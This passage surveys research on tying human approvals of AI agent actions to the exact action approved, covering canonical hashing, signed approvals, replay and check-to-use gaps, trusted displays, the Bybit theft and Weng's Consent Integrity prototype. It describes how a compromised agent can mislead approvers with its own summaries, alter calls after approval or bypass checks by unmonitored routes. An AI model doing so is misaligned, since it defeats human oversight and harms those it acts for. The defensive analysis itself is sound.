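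Kodathala and colleagues examined whether agent runtimes, by default, tie an approval to the exact action approved. They could measure this in eight approval mechanisms. Three passed, including the one in version 0.23.1 of OpenAI's toolkit, which ties each call ID to one fixed version of the call and rejects a resumed run whose arguments differ. Another resisted changes by whoever resumes the run but not by someone who can write to its storage. The other four allowed a changed action to run.

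Limiting each approval to one use proved harder. In five mechanisms, again including OpenAI's, an approved action could run twice if the application went back to an earlier saved state, as might happen innocently when a company restores a backup. The approvals had no expiry date or single-use number, so the restored run had no record that the action had already happened. A developer can fix this by storing used approvals separately from the run.

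Kodathala and colleagues also built an option, "allow similar", that approves more than one call but less than a whole tool. Ticking it fixes every argument except a few that may vary within limits, such as an amount with a cap. Recipients and accounts never vary, and the permission expires after a set time or number of uses. The shop could use this to allow further refunds of up to 25 dollars on order 1042. In tests with simulated reviewers, the option helped a reviewer who read the requests but hurt one who often approved without reading, because a single careless tick also approved later calls.

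### One text and one hash for the refund

To bind an approval to the content of a call, the shop has to recognize the same call when it sees it again. Comparing the text byte by byte is too strict, because these two proposals contain the same values:

```json
{"name": "refund_order", "arguments": {"order_id": "1042", "amount_usd": 40}}
{"arguments": {"amount_usd": 40.0, "order_id": "1042"}, "name": "refund_order"}
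```

(The order number is in quotation marks, as the closed schema requires.) A framework that parses the call and writes it out again may well change the order of the names or the spacing. The shop therefore needs a canonical form, a single agreed text for each value. The best-known one for JSON comes from Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, also known as RFC 8785. A program produces it as follows:

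1. It checks that the input meets the rules of I-JSON, the stricter version of JSON, and stops if it doesn't.
2. It removes the spaces and line breaks between elements.
3. It writes every string with a fixed set of escapes. A line break inside a string always becomes `\n`, for instance, and an ordinary letter always stands for itself.
4. It writes every number as JavaScript would, so `40`, `40.0` and `4e1` all become `40`.
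5. It sorts the names in every object, including nested ones, by their character codes. Lists keep their order, since the order of a list can matter.
6. It encodes the result as bytes in UTF-8, the usual encoding for Unicode text.

Both proposals above then become the same 71 bytes:

```json
{"arguments":{"amount_usd":40,"order_id":"1042"},"name":"refund_order"}
```

Let C(v) be the canonical text of a call v, and let H be a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns text of any length into a 256-bit fingerprint. Some different texts must share a fingerprint, because there are more texts than fingerprints, but nobody knows how to find such a pair for SHA-256. When the clerk approves the refund, the shop stores h₄₀, the hash of the text above. Before paying, the executor computes the hash of the call it has loaded. If the amount is now 400, the comparison fails:

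```
approved:  h₄₀  = H( {"arguments":{"amount_usd":40,"order_id":"1042"},"name":"refund_order"} )
loaded:    h₄₀₀ = H( {"arguments":{"amount_usd":400,"order_id":"1042"},"name":"refund_order"} )
h₄₀ ≠ h₄₀₀, so the executor refuses
```

The two texts differ by a single zero, and the executor can reject the second without knowing anything about refunds.

The fixed number format matters because programs in different languages write some numbers differently. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source project, binds each approval to a hash of the action but writes decimal fractions as Python does. Kodathala and colleagues report that three of five sample fractions would give a different hash in a checker that followed RFC 8785. The checker would then refuse a valid approval, which is safer than accepting an invalid one. The shop avoids the problem by refunding only whole dollars.

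Under this scheme, values that mean the same thing can have different hashes. The number `1042` and the string `"1042"` hash differently even if the shop's software treats them as the same order. Unicode can store the ë in "Zoë" as one character or as an e followed by a separate accent, and the scheme deliberately doesn't convert one form to the other. Differences like these mean the clerk has to make a second request, but they can't make an approval match the wrong refund.

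A system does not need canonicalization if it keeps the exact bytes that the clerk approved and runs those. JSON Web Signature, an older standard, similarly encodes the data in a form that programs leave untouched. Rundgren and colleagues prefer a canonical form because signed data then remains ordinary JSON, which is easier to log and debug. Kodathala and colleagues built a system that uses both methods. It compares hashes if the agent resubmits the call, but it executes its own stored copy.

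A hash alone wouldn't stop the administrator, who could change the amount, compute h₄₀₀ and save it over h₄₀. The approval must therefore include something the administrator can't produce, such as a digital signature. The approval service signs the hash with a private key, and the executor checks the signature with the matching public key. In Kodathala and colleagues' system, the reviewer's phone signs a record containing the hash, an approval ID and a single-use random number. In their scripted tests, calls changed after approval always ran when the approval didn't name the action and never ran when the approval was bound to the hash. They call this result expected, since it follows from the design.

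### What the hash leaves out

In the notation used for match, the hash fixes the message x, but the effect e(x, s) also depends on the state s, so the same call can have a different effect after approval if a file, tool or account has changed.

Suppose the shop has a tool that refunds every order listed in a file, and the clerk approves a call with the argument `"file": "november.csv"`. The canonical text contains the file's name but not its contents. If someone adds a thirteenth order to the twelve in the file, the hash of the call stays the same. The shop can fix this by including a hash of the file's contents in the call.

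Tying an approval to a script's exact action is harder, because scripts read other files. In *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, Hossen (2026) studied 20 public software projects in which an approved file, such as a deployment script, uses other files. During ordinary development, 542 saved changes altered at least one file that the approved run would read, and 296 of these (54.6%) left the approved file untouched. The percentage is imprecise, since three projects account for 203 of the 296 changes, and Hossen chose projects whose runs depend on several files. Even so, hashing only the approved file would often miss a relevant change in projects like these.

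Hossen proposes hashing every file that the run is configured to read. A standing approval would then lapse after about one change in ten, whereas an approval tied to a snapshot of the whole project would lapse after every change. However, the files are hard to list reliably. Hossen asked two coding agents to list them and compute the hash. The agents computed the hash correctly in 61 of 62 records, but in 16 runs on the same deployment they chose five different sets of files. Two of those records omitted every file that described the cloud resources to be created. Hossen concludes that the checking program should treat the agent's list only as a proposal and compare it with a more reliable source, such as the inputs that the deployment tool reports.

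A tool's definition can also change while a refund waits. Suppose the shop's developers decide that `amount_usd` should exclude sales tax, which the function will now add. The approved call still contains 40, and its hash still matches, but the customer receives more than $40. OpenAI suggests storing a version marker with a paused run so that the application can choose the matching code when the run resumes. For its JavaScript toolkit, OpenAI recommends installing two versions side by side if necessary. The shop could also include the tool's version in the hashed record, so that an old approval fails under a new definition. Hossen cites a related flaw in the code editor Cursor, which kept treating a tool server's configuration as approved after its contents had changed. The fix requires a new approval after such a change.

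The account behind an order can change too. The refund call identifies only the order, so if the customer replaces the payment card on file, the money may go to a card the clerk never saw. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes EffectMatch, a system that ties each approval to the current state of the records involved. If someone approves the payment of an invoice and the company then blocks the vendor, the approval no longer authorizes the payment.

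All of these remedies extend what goes into the hash. The shop stores H(C(x, r)) instead of H(C(x)), where r is the part of the state that matters to the reviewer. If the shop leaves the payment card out of r, it misses a change that the clerk would care about. But if it includes its own bank balance, every sale will cancel every waiting refund, and the clerk will have to approve the same refunds repeatedly.

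### Changes between the check and the action

Programmers call this kind of failure "time of check to time of use". A program checks a condition and later acts as if it still held, but the condition has changed in between. When the action needs human approval, the check and the action can be a whole night apart.

Checking r again just before paying shortens the gap but doesn't close it, because the card could still change after the second check. To close it, the shop has to make the check and the action a single atomic operation, meaning one that nothing can interrupt. A database can do this with an instruction such as "record this refund only if the order is still at revision 7". The shop can't include an outside payment provider in its own database operation, but it can name the approved card in the request and let the provider reject the card if it is no longer valid.

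The same technique can limit each approval to one use. EffectMatch marks an approval as used before the action begins, so two workers can't both use it. If a worker crashes after that point, the approval stays marked as used. This prevents a second payment, but a refund that never went out will need a new approval.

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, studied the problem in agents that act without waiting for a person. They began with 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a test environment in which agents handle simulated banking, travel, email and chat. They removed tasks designed for another kind of attack and tasks with only one tool call, since a check and a later action require at least two. This left 66 tasks. The researchers judged by hand that 56 of them had a possible gap, because an early call read something and a later call assumed that it hadn't changed. They then tried three defences:

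- Rewriting the user's request to discourage such plans reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- A monitor looked for risky pairs of tool calls. It detected 25% of the vulnerable cases in AgentDojo's reference solutions and 14% in the agent's own plans.
- Combining two tools into one, so that the model had no turn between them, cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 in the chat environment.

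With all three defences in place, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, and the average gap fell from 1.77 seconds to 0.08. On 66 tasks, the first drop is a difference of about three tasks, too few to show a reliable improvement. The 12% is also hard to reconcile with the finding that 55 of the 66 plans were vulnerable. The shorter gap is the clearer result. The agent ran on GPT-4o, now an old model, but the length of the gap depends more on how the software arranges the calls than on the model's ability.

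Combining tools can't remove the delay while a clerk decides. The shop can combine tools only after the clerk has answered, by making the final check and the payment a single step.

*Atomicity for Agents* (2026) examines a similar problem in agents that operate web browsers, where a page can change after the agent reads it and before the agent clicks. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, groups both studies with work on permissions that outlast their purpose. Rashidi argues that in all of these cases authorization is "checked once and trusted forever". The description also fits a standing approval for a tool, which remains in force however much the calls change.

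### Faramesh and the meaning of an action

RFC 8785 gives equal values the same text, but two tool calls can have different values and the same effect. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) proposes a canonical form for the actions themselves. The software parses the agent's proposal and discards its justification. It then fills in default values, replaces synonyms with terms from a fixed vocabulary and puts the fields in order. In one example, a call to "deploy" a payments service to "prod" and a call to "release" it to "production" become the same record, so they have the same hash.

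A gate between the agent and its tools then evaluates the canonical action against the company's policies and the current state, and returns permit, defer or deny. Deferred actions wait for a person. The person's approval becomes part of the state, and the gate evaluates the action again before it can run. If the shop had blocked the customer in the meantime, this second evaluation could take that into account. The executor accepts only a signed permit for that exact hash. The permit also records the policy version and a hash of the state.

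The gate always gives the same answer for the same action under the same policies and state. If every route to the tools passes through the gate and every executor obeys it, no action can run without its own permit, and nothing runs if the gate fails. Fatmi states both conditions openly, but meeting them takes most of the effort. For example, a maintenance script with its own payment password could bypass the gate and issue refunds. Fatmi suggests issuing passwords and access keys only after a permit is granted and limiting each to the approved action, which would make the conditions easier to meet.

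Merging actions by meaning also carries a risk that RFC 8785 avoids. If the software wrongly treats two actions as equivalent, an approval of one will authorize the other. In Fatmi's example, an email that says "ok" and one that says "ok" followed by a space get the same canonical text. The space hardly matters in an email, but it could change which file a command opens. Fatmi requires that any two proposals with the same effects get the same record. Developers can ensure this for a short list of simple tools, but no program can do it in every case for arbitrary scripts, for the reasons behind Rice's theorem.

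The evaluation used artificial requests on a single workstation. The gate typically took 2.24 milliseconds to decide, and less than 10 milliseconds in 95% of cases. When 64 workers submitted the same action a million times in total, the action ran only once. These figures show that such a gate can be fast and consistent, but not that it would group real agents' proposals correctly or that a company could route everything through it. By Fatmi's formula, about 0.07% of attempts ran without a valid permit even in the test's normal mode. Fatmi attributes this to faults the test introduced on purpose.

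Running only one call per hash could also block a legitimate refund. If a second lamp from order 1042 is also broken, the shop may owe the customer another 40 dollars, and the second refund call would have the same content as the first. Fatmi lets a policy permit repetition for a given kind of action, but including the call ID in the hash would be more precise.

### Payments tied to an amount and a payee

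European banks already had to tie each approval to a specific payment before AI agents began to make payments. Article 5 of the European Union's Delegated Regulation 2018/389 requires "dynamic linking" for remote electronic payments. The payer must see the amount and the payee, and the code that authorizes the payment must be specific to both. If either changes, the code becomes invalid. Kodathala and colleagues use this rule as their model for approving agents' actions.

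Dynamic linking covers less than a hash of the whole call. If a shop owes a customer 40 dollars on each of two orders, the amount and payee are the same for both refunds, so a code for one would also work for the other. This is tolerable for a payment, because the right person still gets the right sum. Other actions don't have two details that matter much more than the rest. In an email, for example, the recipients, the text and the attachments can all be important.

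The rule also can't correct a payer's mistake. In the experiment with bank customers described earlier, some people authorized payments to altered account numbers even though the text message showed those numbers. A linked code would have been valid for those payments.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in 2025, applies the idea to agents that buy things. The user signs a mandate, a record of what the agent may pay for. An open mandate sets limits, such as a payee, currency or budget, and the agent can later make payments within them. Open mandates are looser than the European rule, under which the payer sees the exact amount each time.

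Kodathala and colleagues tested version 0.2.0 of the protocol's sample implementation, which held payments to the signed terms. The amount is a single whole number, so two fields can't contradict each other, and the software identifies a merchant by a fixed ID instead of a name that the merchant can choose. (The sample screen displays the name, however, so the user may not see exactly what the signature covers.)

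The software can enforce a total budget only if the company using the protocol records earlier payments and supplies them with each new one. A signed mandate for 100 dollars doesn't change as the agent spends, so without that record the software would accept a second payment of 60 dollars just as it accepted the first.

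## Showing the reviewer the action itself

A digital signature can bind the executor to a refund the clerk never saw. If the clerk's phone signs the hash of a 400-dollar refund while its screen shows 40 dollars, the executor verifies the signature and pays 400. The shop therefore also has to make sure the screen shows the refund the phone is signing.

Cryptographers faced this problem in the 1990s, as businesses and governments prepared to replace ink signatures with digital ones. In 1998, Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen named the property they wanted "what you see is what you sign". Cryptomathic's *What is WYSIWYS?*, a page from the company Landrock founded, explains that the text on the signer's screen must be authentic and that the signer must be unable to sign a tampered document.

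### Signed files that change their appearance

A digital signature covers the bytes of a file, but people read a page that software draws from those bytes. Kain, Smith and Asokan (2002) found in *Digital Signatures and Electronic Documents* that Word, Excel, PDF and HTML email files could show different contents depending on the date, the reader's computer or a file stored elsewhere, and that several signing products still reported a valid signature. A manager could sign an expense form that showed small sums, and the finance office could open the same form and see large ones.

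Writing d(x) for what a reviewer sees of a message x is correct only if the message alone determines the display. For these files, the display also depends on the state s of the computer that draws the page, so d(x, s) would be more accurate. The signature fixes x but not s, so what the manager sees, d(x, s₁), can differ from what the finance office sees, d(x, s₂).

Kain and colleagues considered four remedies. Developers could use file formats whose contents can't change, or build signing tools that can detect and reject changeable files in each format. A signature could also cover the viewing program and everything else that affects the page, though this may not be feasible. People could also check documents on a computer cut off from outside influences. Austrian law already took the first approach by allowing only formats with a published specification and no "dynamic changes". Kain and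 colleagues doubted that office workers would accept such plain documents, but a refund card needs no macros or linked images, so the shop would lose very little. The college dropped the system it had planned.

Jøsang and AlFayyadh returned to the idea in *Robust WYSIWYS* (2008). They wanted a document to look the same on different computers, particularly the signer's and the one where somebody later verifies the signature.

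Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, object that the phrase "what you see is what you sign" is "intrinsically wrong", because a signer never sees the bits of a document, only one of their possible representations. They are right, but seeing the raw bits wouldn't help a clerk. The signer needs an accurate translation and has to trust whoever supplies it. *What You See Is What You Sign*, by Scheibelhofer, addresses this problem for XML documents by using signed stylesheets. A stylesheet contains the rules for turning data into a page, so a signature on it lets the reader check who wrote the rules.

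### A screen and a button that the agent can't reach

An accurate translation doesn't help the reviewer if malicious software can alter it before it reaches the screen. A trusted path is a display and an input that the party under review can't alter. Both are necessary, because the clerk may approve the wrong refund if an agent can change the display, and the agent can approve a refund without the clerk if it can press the button.

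Smart cards had only part of this protection. A smart card keeps a signing key safe, but it usually has no screen, so its owner can't see what it is signing. *Providing authentication to messages signed with a smart card in hostile environments* (Stabell-Kulø, Arild and Myrvang, 1999) describes a card attached to a computer that its owner can't trust, and adds a separate verification server. The patent *System for providing a trustworthy user interface* (Proudler, 2007) instead puts a second processor in the computer to control the display. This processor has its own memory, which the main system can't modify, and shows users an image stored on their smart card so that they can recognize a genuine screen.

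Another approach is to have a second device check the first. *Display Security for Online Transactions* (Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang, 2010) proposes a way to spare bank customers from comparing long account numbers, which many had done badly in the earlier experiment with text messages. The customer enters a payment on a computer, and the bank sends the details it received to the customer's phone. The phone photographs the computer's screen, converts the picture to text and compares that text with the bank's details. If malware has changed the account number on its way to the bank, the two will differ. An attacker would have to control both devices to hide the change.

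In 60 trials by 12 people, the phone converted the photograph correctly 49 times. Cameras have improved since then, so conversion errors are probably no longer the main obstacle. A clerk's phone could similarly compare the review page with the refund the executor has received. This would directly test whether the two match, but not whether the customer deserved the money.

An AI agent under review often controls the chat window or terminal where the approval request appears. Kodathala and colleagues measured how much it matters who writes the request, using a simulated approver that compared each request with the user's task. The approver allowed a compromised agent's harmful action in 54% of cases when the agent wrote a misleading description, and in 3% when trusted code generated the request from the action itself.

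Fifteen language models also acted as approvers. They caught 30% of the harmful requests with the other displays and 98% with the trusted card. In one example, all 15 approved an email based on the agent's description, then refused it when the card listed a recipient the user hadn't requested. The trusted card also led the models to refuse 16% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, mostly because of a placeholder in the test material. These results show that the card contains the necessary information, but since none of the approvers was a person, they don't show that a tired human approver would use it.

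In these experiments, approving actions on a separate phone made no measurable difference compared with using a trusted card on the agent's own computer. The phone would matter if the agent took control of that computer, but even then, a phone isn't automatically a trusted display. A passkey, the standard kind of signing key that Kodathala and colleagues used, signs the data without showing it, so the user still has to rely on what the web page displays.

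### The Bybit theft

In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, an exchange in Dubai. The FBI's public notice *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) gives that figure and attributes the theft to North Korea. *The ByBit Heist and the Future of U.S. Crypto Regulation*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, calls it the largest cryptocurrency theft in history.

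Bybit's signers approved a transaction whose display did not match what they signed, so the thieves didn't need to forge a signature. Al-Monitor (2025) reports the company's statement that the attackers exploited security protocols during a transaction, and CSIS adds that they did so through software Bybit used to move its funds. Coinspeaker's *FBI Confirms North Korean Hackers Behind Record $1.5 Billion Bybit Theft* describes a fake interface that imitated this software, Safe Wallet. Coinspeaker is a cryptocurrency news site, and the FBI's notice doesn't discuss the signing screen, so the public evidence about what the signers saw is weaker than the evidence about the loss and the culprit.

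Binding an approval to an exact action can't prevent such a theft, because the signatures were valid for the transaction that ran. Requiring more signers doesn't help much either if they all rely on the same screen and it misrepresents the transaction.

### Typed messages and readable wallets

Users of Ethereum, the blockchain involved in the theft, approve actions with a wallet, a program or device that holds their signing keys. A wallet may receive only a long string of hexadecimal digits to sign, which its owner can't interpret. EIP-712, an Ethereum standard first proposed in 2017, lets an application send the wallet a message with named fields and types instead. If the refund shop used it, a message could contain:

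```
Refund(uint256 order_id,uint256 amount_usd)
order_id:    1042
amount_usd:  40
```

The first line describes the type, and `uint256` means a whole number of up to 256 binary digits. The wallet can show the owner the names and values, then compute the hash that it will sign:

```
h = H( 19 01 ‖ D ‖ H( H(T) ‖ 1042 ‖ 40 ) )
```

Here H is Ethereum's hash function, ‖ joins pieces of data, and T is the text of the first line. The fixed bytes `19 01` mark the message as typed data, so nobody can pass it off as an ordinary transaction. D is a hash of details about the application, such as its name, its version and the address of the program that will check the signature.

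Suppose the shop also had a message type called `Discount` with the same two fields. A discount of 40 dollars on order 1042 would contain the same numbers as the refund, but T and h would be different, so a signature for the refund couldn't authorize the discount. D similarly prevents another application from reusing the signature.

The types don't guarantee that the names are accurate. A contract, which is a program stored on the blockchain, determines what happens to the 40, and it could treat the number as something other than dollars. A typed message can also contain a field of raw bytes. Safe's transaction record has typed fields for the destination and the amount, but its `data` field can contain an encoded instruction to another contract. A wallet could display every field accurately and still show its owner that instruction only as hexadecimal.

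Hardware wallets are small devices that keep the signing key away from the user's computer. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, describes how transaction details travel directly from the device's secure chip to its screen, bypassing software that an attacker could alter. This is a trusted path, but the user also has to understand what the screen shows. People in the industry call approving an unreadable transaction "blind signing" and approving a readable one "clear signing".

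In 2024 Ledger, a maker of these devices, proposed ERC-7730, a format for clear signing. For each kind of contract call or typed message, a separate file specifies which fields to show, what to call them and how to format the values. The wallet can then show a payment's recipient and amount in a readable form. As with Scheibelhofer's stylesheets, the owner depends on whoever wrote and checked the file. A file that labelled a permanent permission as a single payment would produce a readable but false screen. The wallet still has only the bytes to show for contracts that nobody has described.

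### Weng's definition of Consent Integrity

Weng adapts this idea to coding agents, whose approval dialogs often contain a summary written by the agent. Under Weng's definition, a system has Consent Integrity if it meets four conditions for every consequential action:

1. A trusted program draws the display from the real action, ignoring the agent's account of it.
2. The display includes every fact that matters for security, such as where data will go, whether the action reads passwords and whether it destroys anything permanently. This applies even if the action is in an encoded form.
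3. The display and the answer travel over a trusted path, so the agent can neither draw on the screen nor answer for the person.
4. No other action can run under the approval.

The first two conditions closely match the requirement that a display be truthful, and the fourth is binding. Weng leaves out intelligibility, since the definition requires the display to be accurate but doesn't require the person to understand it.

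These conditions are harder to meet for agents than for a hardware wallet. The agent normally explains its own action, but here the agent is under suspicion, so the trusted program has to work out the explanation itself. It also has to start from something low-level, such as an instruction to launch a program or write to a file. Weng considers a wallet's transaction readable after light decoding. That is true of a simple payment, but a complicated contract call is much closer to an agent's shell command.

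The second condition is the hardest to meet because no program can explain every action, partly for the reasons behind Rice's theorem. Weng's standard example is a compiled program whose source code isn't available. Weng therefore settles for a guarantee relative to a particular analyzer, the component that works out what an action does. The display must show every relevant fact that the analyzer can reliably extract. If the analyzer can't classify something, the display must mark it as uninspectable or high-risk. The other three conditions stay the same.

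The aim is to have no "silent approval bypasses", cases in which a security-relevant action runs although the display neither showed the relevant fact nor warned that it couldn't. Reviewers then know when an explanation is incomplete. But an analyzer could meet this standard by marking every action as uninspectable, so the guarantee is useful only if the analyzer can also explain a reasonable share of actions.

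### Two tests of the prototype

Weng's prototype is about 500 lines of Python. It decodes disguised commands and reads any local script that a command would run, such as `setup.py` in `python3 setup.py`. It also records where files came from, so it can warn that a script is from the internet. It asks for approval if it finds a danger or can't inspect the action, and lets everything else through. The analysis takes about 0.06 milliseconds per command.

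The first test used GTFOBins, a public catalogue of ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs. Weng turned its entries into 1,330 commands. The prototype flagged 90.0% of them, and 10.0% passed silently. The second test measured the cost to normal work, using 28,798 example commands from tldr-pages, a community guide to command-line tools. The prototype marked 87.0% of these as uninspectable. Weng's figures imply the following breakdown:

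| Result | Catalogued abuses | Normal commands |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that named a danger | 30.5% | 8.9% |
| Prompt marked uninspectable | 59.5% | 87.0% |
| No prompt | 10.0% | 4.1% |

The analyzer explained the danger to the reviewer in fewer than a third of the abuses, so most of the 90.0% consists of commands it couldn't explain.

Prompts were also slightly more common for normal commands (95.9%) than for abuses (90.0%), so seeing a prompt would not have helped a reviewer identify an abuse. Prompts that named a danger were more informative, since they were over three times as common for abuses as for normal commands. Some normal commands deserved a prompt anyway, because they delete files or change the system.

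These comparisons are rough because the two collections cover different programs. The guide includes 6,503 tools, many of them obscure, and counts each example once, while developers use a few familiar commands repeatedly. The share of prompts in a normal working day could therefore be much lower than 95.9%.

The 10.0% may also be a little optimistic. Weng chose the catalogue because someone else had compiled it, but after an earlier version of the prototype let 15.0% of the same abuses through, Weng added checks that reduced the figure. An analyzer usually does better on cases that influenced its design. Weng makes a similar point about a smaller set of 22 malicious cases written for the study, none of which passed silently. An earlier version had also scored perfectly on Weng's own cases while missing common abuses.

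### The list of trusted tools

Every command that passed silently in the first test used a program on the prototype's list of trusted tools. In the second test, 83.4% of the normal commands were uninspectable only because their tool wasn't on that list, which accounts for most of the prompts.

Suppose the shop's agent runs `cp`, which copies files, 60 times a day. If `cp` is off the list, the clerk gets 60 prompts a day, nearly all for harmless copies. If the shop adds `cp` to the list, the clerk gets no prompt even when the agent is about to copy an old file over the current order records. Without a better analyzer, the shop has to accept one of these problems. Weng argues that this tradeoff is unavoidable for any program that examines commands from outside, before they run.

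The choice is worse for some tools than for others, though. The analyzer can look at a trusted tool's arguments and warn, for example, if `cp` would write outside the agent's working folder. Checks of this kind reduced the silent passes from 15.0% to 10.0%. Each check requires somebody to understand the tool, and Weng describes the work as a treadmill because tools and abuses keep changing.

A developer could also reduce the number of prompts by asking a person only when an agent departs from its expected path. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) discusses this approach but treats the right threshold as an open question. The threshold probably depends on the job. A shop might tolerate a prompt for every payment its agent makes, but probably not for every file it reads.

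Weng, the paper's only author, describes it as a first formulation with a proof of concept. The prototype analyzes commands and refuses any that change after approval, but it doesn't intercept a real agent's actions or provide a trusted path, both of which Weng assumes. If an agent could reach the network or the file system by a route the prototype didn't monitor, none of the four conditions would hold for actions taken by that route. The tests involved no commercial agents or human subjects, so they can't show whether people would make better decisions with this display.

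### What a low-level action means

The same refund looks different at different points in the shop's software. The executor turns the `refund_order` call into a request to the payment provider, which the operating system sends over the network as encrypted bytes. A program that watches only the network could accurately report "Sends 600 bytes to the payment provider", but it would report the same thing for a 40-dollar refund and a 400-dollar one. A program that reads the tool call can show the amount, but its display is accurate only if the code that handles the call does what the call describes.

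A designer therefore has to choose where to observe the action. Observing it close to the machine requires less trust in other software but gives a poorer explanation. A display outside the agent can explain a low-level action well only if someone trustworthy has already recorded what such actions mean, as the shop's developers have for `refund_order`. If the agent wrote a script a minute ago, only the agent has described its purpose. An outside program can report little more than what the script can do, though "Reads customer records and connects to the internet" would still be a useful warning.

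Web browsers are an awkward middle case. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) builds Consent Integrity into a browser that an agent operates. The software draws a card from a record of the actual web action, shows it outside the agent's reach, ties the approval to that action and refuses the action by default. The benchmark has 24 scenarios, including legitimate tasks, in which simulated users confirm the actions. Such a browser can read the form the agent is about to submit and the values in it. It can't determine what the website's server will do with them, so a button labelled "Continue" might place an order.

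Richer typed actions would help because the people who define a type can also define how to display it. Kodathala and colleagues' trusted card starts from a typed description of the tool call, while Weng's prototype has to reconstruct the meaning of a command. The approvers' 98% catch rate and the prototype's 30.5% both fit the view that preserving an action's meaning is easier than recovering it, but they measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't measure the benefit of typed actions.

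Types help only with actions developers anticipated, so a coding agent will still need some free-form commands. If those commands can't make payments or release software, an "uninspectable" label on them matters less, because they can't take the actions the company most wants a person to review.

Some facts that matter to a reviewer aren't in the action at any level. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that a series of actions can add up to something the user wouldn't allow, even if each one seems acceptable. A $40 refund on order 1042 may be reasonable, unless it is the customer's fifth this month for the same lamp. The shop's trusted code can look up the earlier refunds and put the total on the card.
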